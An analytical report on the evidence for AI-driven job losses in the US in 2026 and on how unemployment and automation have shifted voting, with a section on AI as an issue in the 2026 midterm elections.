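The most quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which sorts announced job cuts by the reason the employer gives and has counted AI as a separate reason since 2023. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

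The 21% share makes the growth in AI-related cuts look larger than it was. These cuts rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, but their share of all cuts more than quadrupled because employers announced far fewer cuts of other kinds. The total fell by 41% to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Government accounted for more than half of that drop, after announcing nearly 300,000 cuts by the same point in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 AI-related cuts would have been 12% of all cuts.

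Spread over 11 months, the AI figure comes to about 12,900 cuts a month. Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, reports an official count of 1.567 million layoffs and discharges in October 2026. The cuts that employers attribute to AI are therefore equal to about 0.8% of the people who lose their jobs in a typical month. If those cuts tripled, and all the extra ones took effect at once, total layoffs would rise by less than 2%.

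The comparison is rough because the two counts measure different things. The official figure comes from a survey of workplaces and includes people fired for misconduct, seasonal workers whose jobs have ended and staff of small firms that closed. Most of these employers never announce the job losses, and announced cuts of every kind equal only about 4% of the official count. Some of the unannounced layoffs may involve AI too. Announced cuts, however, may be years away or never happen. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

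The monthly numbers also vary widely. In March 2026, employers cited AI for 15,341 job cuts, 25% of the month's total and more than any other reason, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026). The number had fallen to roughly 1,300 by October but rose to 20,992 in November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). A few large companies can cause swings this large through the timing of their announcements, so one month's figure is a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs.

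Technology companies had dominated earlier AI-related cuts, but in November consumer-goods makers and insurers cited AI too. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. CFi.CN names Allstate, a large insurer that is reducing staff as part of an AI efficiency program. If other insurers follow, AI layoffs will have spread from software companies to claims offices, the kind of workplace many people know from experience. Some AI-related cuts are outside offices, including those to Procter & Gamble's product-supply staff, who make and ship its goods.

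Economists at Goldman Sachs concluded in November 2026 that there had been no wave of layoffs yet. Official data support this conclusion, with only 1% of employees laid off or discharged in October. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes that rate as near historic lows. But neither the layoff rate nor Goldman's count of AI layoffs includes people whom employers decided not to hire.

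### Why employers blame AI, or avoid mentioning it

A company that says it needs fewer people because of AI sounds more modern and better run than one that blames the same layoffs on weak sales or overhiring. Investors may therefore reward the AI explanation and punish the others.

Block, the payments company led by Jack Dorsey, is the clearest example of mixed causes. In 2026 it was among the technology companies that linked large layoffs to AI, announcing that it would dismiss nearly half its staff. But *The US Labor Market Confounds with its Countercurrents* (Richter, 2026) reports that Block's workforce had grown from 3,900 to 12,500 between 2020 and 2022, and that Dorsey conceded on X that the company had over-hired during the pandemic. Half of 12,500 is still 60% more than 3,900. AI may well have helped Block run with fewer people, but the company had tripled in size in two years and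 would have had room to cut without it.

Executives at the same company may also give different reasons for layoffs, which makes it harder to count those caused by AI. When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources wrote to staff about how quickly AI was changing business. Days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, but by Amazon's culture.

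Some cases fall between a machine replacing a worker and a manager using AI as an excuse. Some companies cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later. Others cut staff or stop hiring because they need the money for AI. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, told S&P Global (2025) that she did not think AI was replacing many jobs yet, but that companies were investing heavily in the hope that it would, which "might be displacing hiring". Counts based on employers' stated reasons put workers who lose out this way in the same category as people whose tasks AI has taken over.

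Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a useful test from Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast, which requires a layoff plan citing AI to name the work that AI changes. Somebody could check an insurer's statement that software now reads its claim forms, but not a statement that AI has made the company "leaner".

Employers also have reasons not to cite AI when they cut jobs. Doing so can frighten the remaining staff, annoy customers and attract the attention of unions and legislators. A company can usually call the same decision a restructuring, which was the stated reason for 128,255 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). In New York, where the state's layoff form includes a question about AI, no employer cited it in the first year. So the count of AI-related cuts wrongly includes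 some cuts and misses others, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

The count is also never reduced when a company reverses its decision to cut jobs. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant and let the workers stay.

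Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring in 2023 and said early in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Some of the new work was remote and flexible, so the new jobs were not necessarily the same as the old ones.

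Both companies used the AI of 2024 and early 2025. Current systems are much better, so a company that replaced its call center today might have less reason to regret it. The reversals are better evidence that managers overestimate the AI they buy than that customer service jobs are safe.

### The missing 1.5 million

Counting jobs avoids relying on employers' explanations, which may be unreliable. In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a new organization that helps workers adapt to AI, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

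The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to 2026, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or about 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for almost half of the gap. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that would have been added if the earlier trend had continued.

A gap like this depends heavily on the years used to draw the trend. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that the main office sectors added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023. If that growth had continued until October 2026, there would have been about 2.1 million more jobs than at the peak, and the gap would be 2.8 million instead of 1.5 million. But that decade is a poor baseline because it ends with the pandemic hiring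 boom. The researchers chose a more cautious baseline that stops in 2019, though office work might not have kept growing at its old pace.

The answer also depends on how white-collar work is defined. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, has defined its core by sector. A sector count includes a bank's security guard but not a hospital's accountant. It can also change when a company closes its payroll department and pays an outside firm to do the same work.

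The report names two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Over-hiring can explain why employment fell from its 2023 peak, but it explains less convincingly why employment ended up well below its pre-pandemic path, unless companies cut too deeply. Interest rates could explain that shortfall, since expensive borrowing discourages the new projects that companies hire for. Offshoring could too. LinkedIn's *Building a future of work that works* (2026) describes companies moving work to teams abroad, especially in India, and in January it blamed the weak market on broad economic conditions more than on AI.

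Timing is the main reason to doubt that AI explains the whole gap. Office employment peaked in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies had reorganized any work around AI. Output in these sectors kept growing while the number of workers fell, which could mean that AI was making each worker more productive or that companies were dismissing people who had too little to do. RBC argues in *Frozen job ladder* that a real break caused by AI should appear in national productivity, which grew by more than 3% a year when computers and the internet spread. The bank found no such growth and considered it too early to blame AI, although it found that employment had fallen furthest behind its earlier trend in finance, insurance and information services, where companies are most optimistic about AI.

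RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. According to the Rockefeller Foundation (2026), technology companies and governors helped launch it, and it plans to design and test retraining programs. Because its purpose is to prepare workers for AI, it has some reason to find that they need preparation. Its arithmetic may still be right, and the report says that AI may not explain the whole gap.

The report's figures on job advertisements come closer to isolating AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. The difference is modest, and the average includes the unusual hiring of 2021 and 2022. But a general slowdown would not obviously affect beginners only in the industries that use AI.

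Office hiring may also be recovering. Irwin reports that in October 2026, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. This is only one month of data, and the hiring rate did not change. But if openings keep rising and companies fill them, interest rates and caution will look like better explanations for the missing jobs than AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

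The best-known evidence that AI is causing job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first published in August 2025 by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering millions of workers. They grouped occupations by exposure to AI and tracked the number of workers of different ages in each group every month.

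The number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell after late 2022, while the number of older workers in those occupations did not. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its peak. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and were much harder to find where people use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

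Technology companies went through many changes in those years, so the economists also compared workers within the same company in the same month. If a company freezes all hiring because its sales are weak, the freeze affects its exposed and unexposed young workers alike, and the comparison cancels it out. The economists still found a 13% relative decline in employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs, and they raised that estimate to 16% in a revision that November.

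A relative decline of 16% could mean that exposed jobs fell by about 8% while the least exposed jobs grew by 10%, so multiplying the 16% by the number of young office workers would not give the number of jobs AI has destroyed. The records also cover only whether a company's employees do work that AI could in principle do, not whether the company uses AI.

The Budget Lab at Yale University reached a much calmer conclusion with different data. In October 2025 it began to publish regular updates on how fast the mix of occupations in the US is changing, using the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Its measure, the dissimilarity index, is half the sum of the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring whether each change is up or down:

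D = ½ Σ |share now − share at the start|

If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rise from 10% to 12%, the index is 2%, so 2% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. In its first report, the Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. It found no discernible disruption of the labor market as a whole.

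These findings are compatible, because the Yale index would hardly register the losses that the Stanford economists found. Suppose young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers, and 16% of them have to switch occupations. The index would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from noise in a household survey. It would not rise at all if a software company replaced its junior programmers with senior ones, since both belong to the same occupation. The Yale result is good evidence against a large disruption across the economy, but it is little evidence about whether a 23-year-old can find a job as a programmer.

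The more serious objection to the Stanford study is that the slump began too early for AI to have caused it. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. Job ads for software developers on Indeed peaked in the first half of that year and were falling by the time ChatGPT appeared on November 30. Recent graduates had already lost their usual advantage over other workers in finding work, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A change in tax law that year also made software developers more expensive to employ, because companies could no longer deduct the whole cost at once.

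Comparing workers within a company answers only part of this objection. When interest rates rise, a company may cancel new projects but keep maintaining its existing products. Junior programmers often work on the new projects, so they would suffer more than the company's receptionists even without AI. The early part of the decline almost certainly had causes like this. But such causes don't explain as well why the decline continued for years, why it reached customer service, and why it was worst where AI does the task by itself.

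Two other studies tried to measure AI use directly. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard examined 285,000 US companies and counted those advertising for people to integrate AI into the business as adopters. From early 2023, adopters employed fewer junior workers relative to other companies, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. But companies that advertise for AI specialists may have been unusual to begin with. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' survey answers about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours, and found no significant effect on either. Their records end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could carry out long tasks.

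Simpler figures on young workers can make a halt in graduate hiring look like mass dismissals. At large public technology companies, employees aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0% of the workforce in January 2023 to 6.8% in July 2025, as ABC17 News reports from data on more than 120,000 people. A company that dismissed nobody but stopped recruiting graduates, for whatever reason, would show much the same fall, because about half of the original group would have turned 26 by July 2025.

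Beginners may also be shut out of entry-level jobs that still exist. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the consulting firm PwC suggesting that employers now ask for more in these roles than young applicants can offer. A count of entry-level vacancies would not show this.

Together, the four studies make it more likely than not that AI has reduced hiring of young people in software and customer service. The evidence that it has done so across office work is weak, and the evidence that it has put large numbers of experienced workers out of a job is weaker still. All four studies rely mainly on data from 2025 or earlier, so they could be missing the effects of the much stronger systems that companies bought in 2026.

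### Losses without victims

If AI is hurting workers mostly by reducing hiring, few of the people affected will know it, like the recruits the hypothetical insurer never hired. When a company dismisses fifty claims clerks, each has a letter, a date and an employer to blame, and a reporter can interview them. But if it leaves fifty vacancies unfilled instead, thousands of possible applicants just have a slightly worse chance of finding work that year.

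They are also hard to find in official statistics. The household survey distinguishes unemployed people who lost a job from those looking for their first one, but it cannot show whether AI removed a vacancy. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and works in a café counts as employed. If she goes back to university and stops looking for work, she is not counted in the labor force. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that even establishing who is unemployed is surprisingly difficult, and this has to be done before anyone can explain why.

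Low turnover makes the cause even harder to identify. Only 2.1% of workers quit in October 2026, and companies have fewer jobs to fill when employees stay. Graduates are finding fewer openings partly because nervous workers are keeping the jobs they have. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, in *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis* (2026), described a job market in November that was holding steady while new entrants still struggled.

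Better records of layoffs would therefore settle only part of the dispute. Researchers also need to know how many people of each age and occupation a company hired before and after it began to use AI, and how those numbers compare with hiring at similar companies that did not use it. The Census Bureau already asks companies about their use of AI, and state unemployment insurance programs collect wage records for nearly every employee. Linking the two would be a large improvement, but most states do not record each person's occupation, so researchers may be unable to tell a junior analyst from a janitor.

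The competing explanations also lead to different predictions. If interest rates are responsible, junior hiring should recover when borrowing becomes cheaper, both at companies that use AI and at those that don't. If over-hiring is responsible, it should recover once companies have worked through their surplus staff. If AI is responsible, the gap in junior hiring between heavy users of AI and other companies should widen as the systems improve, and it should also appear in countries that had no pandemic hiring boom. Companies' hiring plans would be more direct evidence, because they list the posts managers requested and why requests were refused, but companies rarely share them.

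## How automation and unemployment have changed votes

Past job losses have shifted votes, mostly toward the nationalist right, but only by enough to decide close elections. The best-studied causes of these losses are industrial robots and Chinese imports. Both mainly hurt factory workers, so their effects may not predict how people will vote if AI displaces office workers.

### Robots, imports and the vote

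Places with many robots also tend to have more factories and fewer graduates than other places, and any of these differences might explain how they vote. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, tried to isolate the effect of robots on the 2016 US presidential election. They had no count of the robots in each area, so they estimated its exposure from its industries:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs in 2011) × (national rise in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry, 2011–2015)

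A town with a car plant scores high and a university town scores low. The study compared this score with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

Each additional robot per thousand workers in a county was associated with an extra Republican gain of 2.0 percentage points. When Frey and colleagues compared only counties in the same state and adjusted for education, race, age, unemployment, manufacturing, offshoring and Chinese imports, the figure fell to 0.5 points. Most of the 2.0-point association was therefore due to other differences between the counties.

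Even the adjusted figure could mislead. If car sales had slumped in those years, the slump might have both pushed manufacturers to automate and angered their workers. Economists deal with this by using an instrumental variable, keeping only the part of the exposure that some older or outside fact predicts. Frey and colleagues used each area's mix of industries in 1980, which no event of the 2010s could have altered, and the estimate rose to 1.3 points. A second version, based on robot adoption in Europe, predicted American exposure too weakly to be of much use once they included every control. The 1.3-point estimate could still be biased, since an area's industries in 1980 could also have affected its vote in 2016 through decades of plant closures unrelated to new robots.

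Robots probably helped Donald Trump, but it is much less certain that they decided the election, which is the claim the study is best known for. Frey and colleagues calculated that if exposure to robots had grown 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points, and without it Trump would still have become president. The calculation also uses the 1.3-point estimate. With the 0.5-point estimate, only Michigan would have gone to Clinton instead of Trump.

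David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi used a similar method to study imports from China in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020). To exclude purely American causes, they predicted each industry's import competition from China's exports to other rich countries. People in areas that faced more competition watched more Fox News, and those areas became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress. Exposed majority-white counties became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, but exposed majority-minority counties became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same economists estimated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese imports had grown half as fast.

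Two research teams credited different shocks with swinging the same three states. Both could be right, because the election was so close that anything that lowered a candidate's vote share by a point was enough to change the result.

European elections have many parties, so their results show more precisely which kinds of parties gained votes. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) examined 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016 and found that districts more exposed to robots moved toward nationalist and radical-right parties.

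A person's current job can understate their exposure to automation, because automation may already have changed what work they do. A man who would once have built cars and now delivers parcels would look safe from robots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots were introduced, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. In 13 countries, more exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for nativism, cultural traditionalism, globalization and fear of losing status. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job* gives the effect as 2.8 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 4.8%. The effect is large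 relative to that baseline, but most exposed voters still chose other parties.

This measure is especially relevant to AI because it includes people who never got the job. If AI eliminates jobs mainly by reducing hiring, many of those who lose out will be in the same position as the parcel driver, and they may notice that they are worse off than people like them used to be.

Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer reviewed this research in the *Annual Review of Political Science* in 2022. They considered it fairly well established that workers in routine jobs had lost most from recent technology and were disproportionately likely to support populist parties. They also noted that digital technology had created a large group of winners, who tend to support the status quo. Researchers understood least how a threat to people's jobs affects their votes, partly because voters may blame the wrong cause.

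### Why the losers moved right

In surveys, people who lose from automation ask for redistribution. Anelli and colleagues cite two studies in which workers in more automatable jobs wanted the government to do more about inequality. But in their own data, the left did not gain votes from the spread of robots, and the mainstream left seems to have lost votes.

They think this is partly because of what the parties offered. By the 2000s, the mainstream left and right had similar economic policies, and after the financial crisis governments had little money for expensive promises. The radical right promised general protection from trade and immigration, and sometimes from automation itself, through taxes on companies that installed robots. Voters did not have to work out which of these had cost them their jobs. People tend to favor trade barriers after job losses even when technology caused the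 losses.

Unions used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties, but automation weakened the unions. Piero Stanig told PsyPost (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) that he suspected the decline of unions was one reason the reaction to automation was right-wing. Consistent with this, *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) later found that union membership fell in western European regions more exposed to robots, though this does not prove that stronger unions would have kept those voters on the left.

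There may also be a more direct psychological link between automation and attitudes to immigrants. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, people who had to choose which workers to dismiss picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. A party hostile to immigration can benefit from that reaction without mentioning automation.

Many Americans did blame machines. In a 2014 poll cited by Frey and colleagues, 35% of unemployed adults of prime working age gave technology as a reason they were out of work, and 32% named jobs going overseas. In 2017, 85% of Americans favored restricting machines to dangerous jobs. But Trump hardly mentioned technology in 2016, and no major candidate promised to limit automation. Some politicians now campaign on AI and jobs, though Chueri and Törnberg (2026) report in *Meeting the Coming Wave* that radical-right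 parties in parliaments mostly treat AI as an opportunity.

The remaining explanation is loss of status. The political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall argue that workers who lose well-paid factory jobs also lose the respect that came with them. Welfare payments cannot restore this respect, but a party that praises hard work and the old way of life can seem to offer it. If they are right, even generous compensation might not prevent a backlash against AI.

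### Can money replace a job?

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Julian Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, the AI developer, which supported the survey. His theory begins with the income that would persuade somebody to give up a job:

required income = salary + (other benefits of the job − other benefits of life without it) ÷ value of an extra dollar

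The other benefits of a job are purpose, companionship and status. For someone who works only for money, the second term is zero, so full pay fully compensates them for losing the job. If a job provides a lot that life without it does not, the person who loses it is worse off even on full pay.

Jacobs sorted workers into four types by what they rated most important in their work. A third were "intrinsic" workers, who valued purpose, learning and contributing to society, and 26% were "transactional" workers, who valued pay and benefits. Another 23% were "community" workers and 17% were "status-driven" workers. The mix varied by country but hardly by income. In the United States, transactional workers were the largest group, at 38%, and only 11% were status-driven.

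He then asked people whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. About three quarters said they would quit for their full salary or less. A fifth refused even 120%, a share that was nearly the same among rich and poor. Intrinsic workers refused most often, at 23%, and transactional workers least often, at 14%.

Status-driven workers were the easiest to buy out, although the status explanation predicts that they would be among the hardest. Half of them would leave for 70% of their pay, while half of transactional and community workers would leave for 80% and half of intrinsic workers for 90%. Jacobs suggests that status-driven workers would use the money to look for a more prestigious job or start a business, as 55% of them said they would. That is plausible, and it also shows a weakness of the test. The theory of lost status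 is about the humiliation of being replaced by a machine, which a person who resigns with a guaranteed income has not suffered.

The survey's political results don't support a simple version of the theory either. Workers who thought AI would take their job were no more likely than others to favor a right-wing or populist party, and those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were, if anything, less likely. But British workers who expected such harm were more inclined to think the political system was rigged, and this link was strongest among status-driven workers. Some of the resentment that Gidron and Hall describe may exist without having changed how people vote.

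All of these results are correlations from a single survey. Gloomy people may both expect to lose their jobs and distrust politicians, and Jacobs says he cannot tell which causes the other. The income offers were hypothetical, the Indian sample was unusually educated and urban, and almost a third of the workers he classified had rated two or three motives equally, so a tie-breaking rule decided their type. Most importantly, the people he classified still had jobs, and their fears may be a poor guide to how they would vote after losing those jobs.

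The results are encouraging about compensation, despite the fifth who refused, because most people would give up their job in exchange for their full salary. But governments seldom offer that much. Unemployment benefits in the United States typically replace less than half of a worker's earlier pay and usually end within six months.

### Telling people that automation is coming

Experiments can avoid the problem of gloomy respondents by choosing at random who receives bad news. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang reported three experiments in which she told some American workers about the present and future effects of automation on jobs. These workers became more likely to see automation as a threat to American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. Zhang had thought that learning the real cause of job losses might lead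 workers to stop blaming foreigners, but it did not.

Perhaps the threat seemed too distant. Anil Menon and Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* by telling Americans that experts expected AI to transform work by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Hearing an early date made people slightly more anxious about losing jobs but hardly affected their support for retraining or a basic income.

A short text in a survey is a weak substitute for a layoff or months of news about layoffs, and some participants may have heard the message before. Still, credible warnings about the future had almost no effect, whereas the research on robots found that votes shifted in places where machines had been replacing workers for years. This is evidence against the idea that forecasts alone will produce strong public demands for AI policy, though they might if politicians and the press repeated them for much longer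 than an experiment lasts.

### What two points of unemployment would mean

Andy Hall sets the threshold for a backlash at a two-point rise in unemployment that people blame on AI. In his Free Systems essay he calls the number arbitrary, but bases it on recent estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote when unemployment rises by one point. A two-point loss of votes would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024, because he won the popular vote by about 1.5 points and moving two points from one candidate to the other changes the gap by four.

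The US labor force is about 170 million people, so a two-point rise in the unemployment rate means about 3.4 million more people out of work. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Even if every cut had taken effect and nobody affected had found another job, these cuts would have raised unemployment by less than 0.1 points. At that pace, they would take about 22 years to reach 3.4 million. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would add only 0.9 points if everyone who might have held them were unemployed, and most of those people are doing something else.

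Unemployment can rise without more layoffs, so the threshold may be closer than that comparison suggests. The number of unemployed people depends on how many lose or start looking for work each month and on how long they take to find it. If the monthly number stayed the same but the average search took 50% longer, unemployment would rise from 4.1% to about 6.1%. A broad slowdown in hiring could therefore take the country past Hall's threshold while AI layoffs stayed few. But it would also make the second half of his condition, a clear story that AI is to blame, harder to meet.

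The estimate behind the threshold implies that the party in power loses votes steadily as unemployment rises, with no sudden turn. It also measures how much voters punish that party, not whether they want AI laws. Voters could vote out a president over unemployment and elect a successor who wants to build AI faster.

Most of the votes that move after a rise in unemployment belong to people who still have jobs. Suppose half of the 3.4 million newly unemployed vote, half of those had supported the president's party, and all of those supporters switch. That is 850,000 votes, or about 0.5% of the 155 million cast in 2024, so the other 1.5 points must come from other voters. The economist George Stigler noticed this mismatch in 1973. Hall's explanation, which comes from later work by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, is that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves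 are doing. For example, if a bank stops hiring analysts, its current analysts can see that they would struggle to find another job.

The one-for-one rule comes from a period when unemployment usually rose as the economy shrank. Voters may have been punishing presidents for falling incomes and failing businesses as well as lost jobs. If AI raised unemployment while output and share prices grew, people who kept their jobs might feel richer and forgive the government. A two-point rise in unemployment would then lose it fewer votes than Hall's rule implies. Hall, however, expects such a boom to make voters angrier.

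The 2016 election offers some support for him. Unemployment had fallen from nearly 8% to below 5% since the previous presidential election, yet counties more exposed to robots turned further against the president's party. National growth did not cancel out local losses. But studies that compare counties can show only which places moved more than others, not how the whole country would vote if AI reduced hiring almost everywhere at once.

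### Would office workers react like factory workers?

Office workers already seem more worried about AI than manual and service workers. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Office workers are also more educated and urban than factory workers, and in the United States more Democratic. Hall reports that five states account for about half of American use of Anthropic's Claude models, though only 38% of working-age Americans live there. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, has predicted that AI will weaken largely Democratic voters with humanities degrees and strengthen working-class people with vocational training.

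That forecast may be wrong about who loses. The economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla point out that a complex job combines many tasks, and a company cannot eliminate the job while a person still has to do some of those tasks. Simpler jobs outside the professions might disappear first, even if AI is worse at their individual tasks than at professional ones.

If office workers do lose most, the radical right will find them harder to win over. It appealed to factory workers through nostalgia for industrial towns and for a male breadwinner with a steady job, and that nostalgia has little to offer a 24-year-old woman who cannot find work as an analyst. The research on Chinese imports also suggests that economic shocks push people further in the direction they already lean, since the same competition helped conservatives in some counties and liberals in others. If that pattern holds, displaced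 office workers would move further left. Jacobs found that white-collar workers in Britain who feared for their jobs were slightly more favorable to redistribution, while manual workers with the same fear were not. Hall also expects the populist turn to begin among knowledge workers on the urban left.

A move to the left in large cities would have less effect on who becomes president than the factory workers' move to the right did. The factory workers' shift mattered in Michigan and Pennsylvania because those states were closely divided, but a Democratic candidate gains nothing from winning California by a few more points. Anger in large cities would have more effect on which Democrats win primaries, and therefore on what the party proposes to do about AI.

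The first reaction may also not last. Factory workers once voted mainly for the left but moved away over decades, as unions shrank and left-wing parties turned to other voters. Most American office workers already lack a union. If the parties they now support cannot find them work, they may become willing to vote for anyone who promises it, as the factory workers did.

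## Voters and parties in 2026

Job losses were one of several worries about AI in the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, but there is little sign that this worry decided many votes. The campaigns focused more on electricity bills, data centers and the influence of technology companies.

Democrats won the 2026 midterms easily. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, counts 256 House seats for Democrats to 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. WilmerHale calls AI a newly prominent issue and notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, but also on utility bills and children's use of chatbots.

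### How voters ranked AI

In the poll that Andy Hall cited in May, at most 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected the last polls before the vote, and the numbers were still tiny after six months of campaigning. In a New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of voters said AI or data centers mattered most to their choice, which tied the issue for 19th place. The economy came first with 22%. In battleground states the figure for AI was still below 1%, but AI ranked above crime, guns and racism. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. The pollsters asked different questions, so these numbers don't form a trend.

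Exit polls seem to contradict them. Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), a guide to the groups that spend money on AI politics, reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers alone were a major factor for over half of voters.

Both sets of results can be right. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues "major". It is also easy to say yes when a pollster brings up a subject that has been in the news all year. And an issue can be a major factor without changing someone's vote. CBS News found that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

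None of these questions separates jobs from the other reasons to dislike AI. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll cared most about economics and strongly preferred the Democrats on it. Some fear for jobs may be hidden in such answers, since a bank analyst who expects a chatbot to replace her might well tell a pollster that her main concern is the economy. The 0.5% is therefore a minimum, but with unemployment at about 4% and layoffs near historic lows, AI is unlikely to explain much of the 22% who chose the economy.

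Journalists disagreed about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victories. In TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that anger over data centers helped fuel them, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) qualified this two days later in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggesting that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the feeling that government serves the wealthy. That is probably true but nearly impossible to test, because so many issues touch on the economy.

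A better argument for AI's influence is that a small group of voters can matter if it cares enough. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of political groups that favors AI safety rules, made this point before the election. Hashim and colleagues compared AI with guns and abortion, which have swung elections without ever being a top-five issue for most voters. In 2026 the Democrats' margins were so large that a fraction of a percent of the vote could have changed very few results, though it might have mattered in a closer year.

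### What the candidates talked about

Campaigns spend money on the subjects they think will move votes, so their advertising is some evidence of what voters care about. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

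Most of the advertising that journalists described was not about jobs. The Democrats' House campaign committee publishes suggested messages on its website for outside groups, with which it may not legally coordinate in private. It mentioned AI or data centers in almost half of the key battleground races, and its favorite attack was on Republicans who had "backed a bill to give data center developers $80b in tax breaks". One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Republicans joined in as well: a super PAC with Trump's backing attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.)

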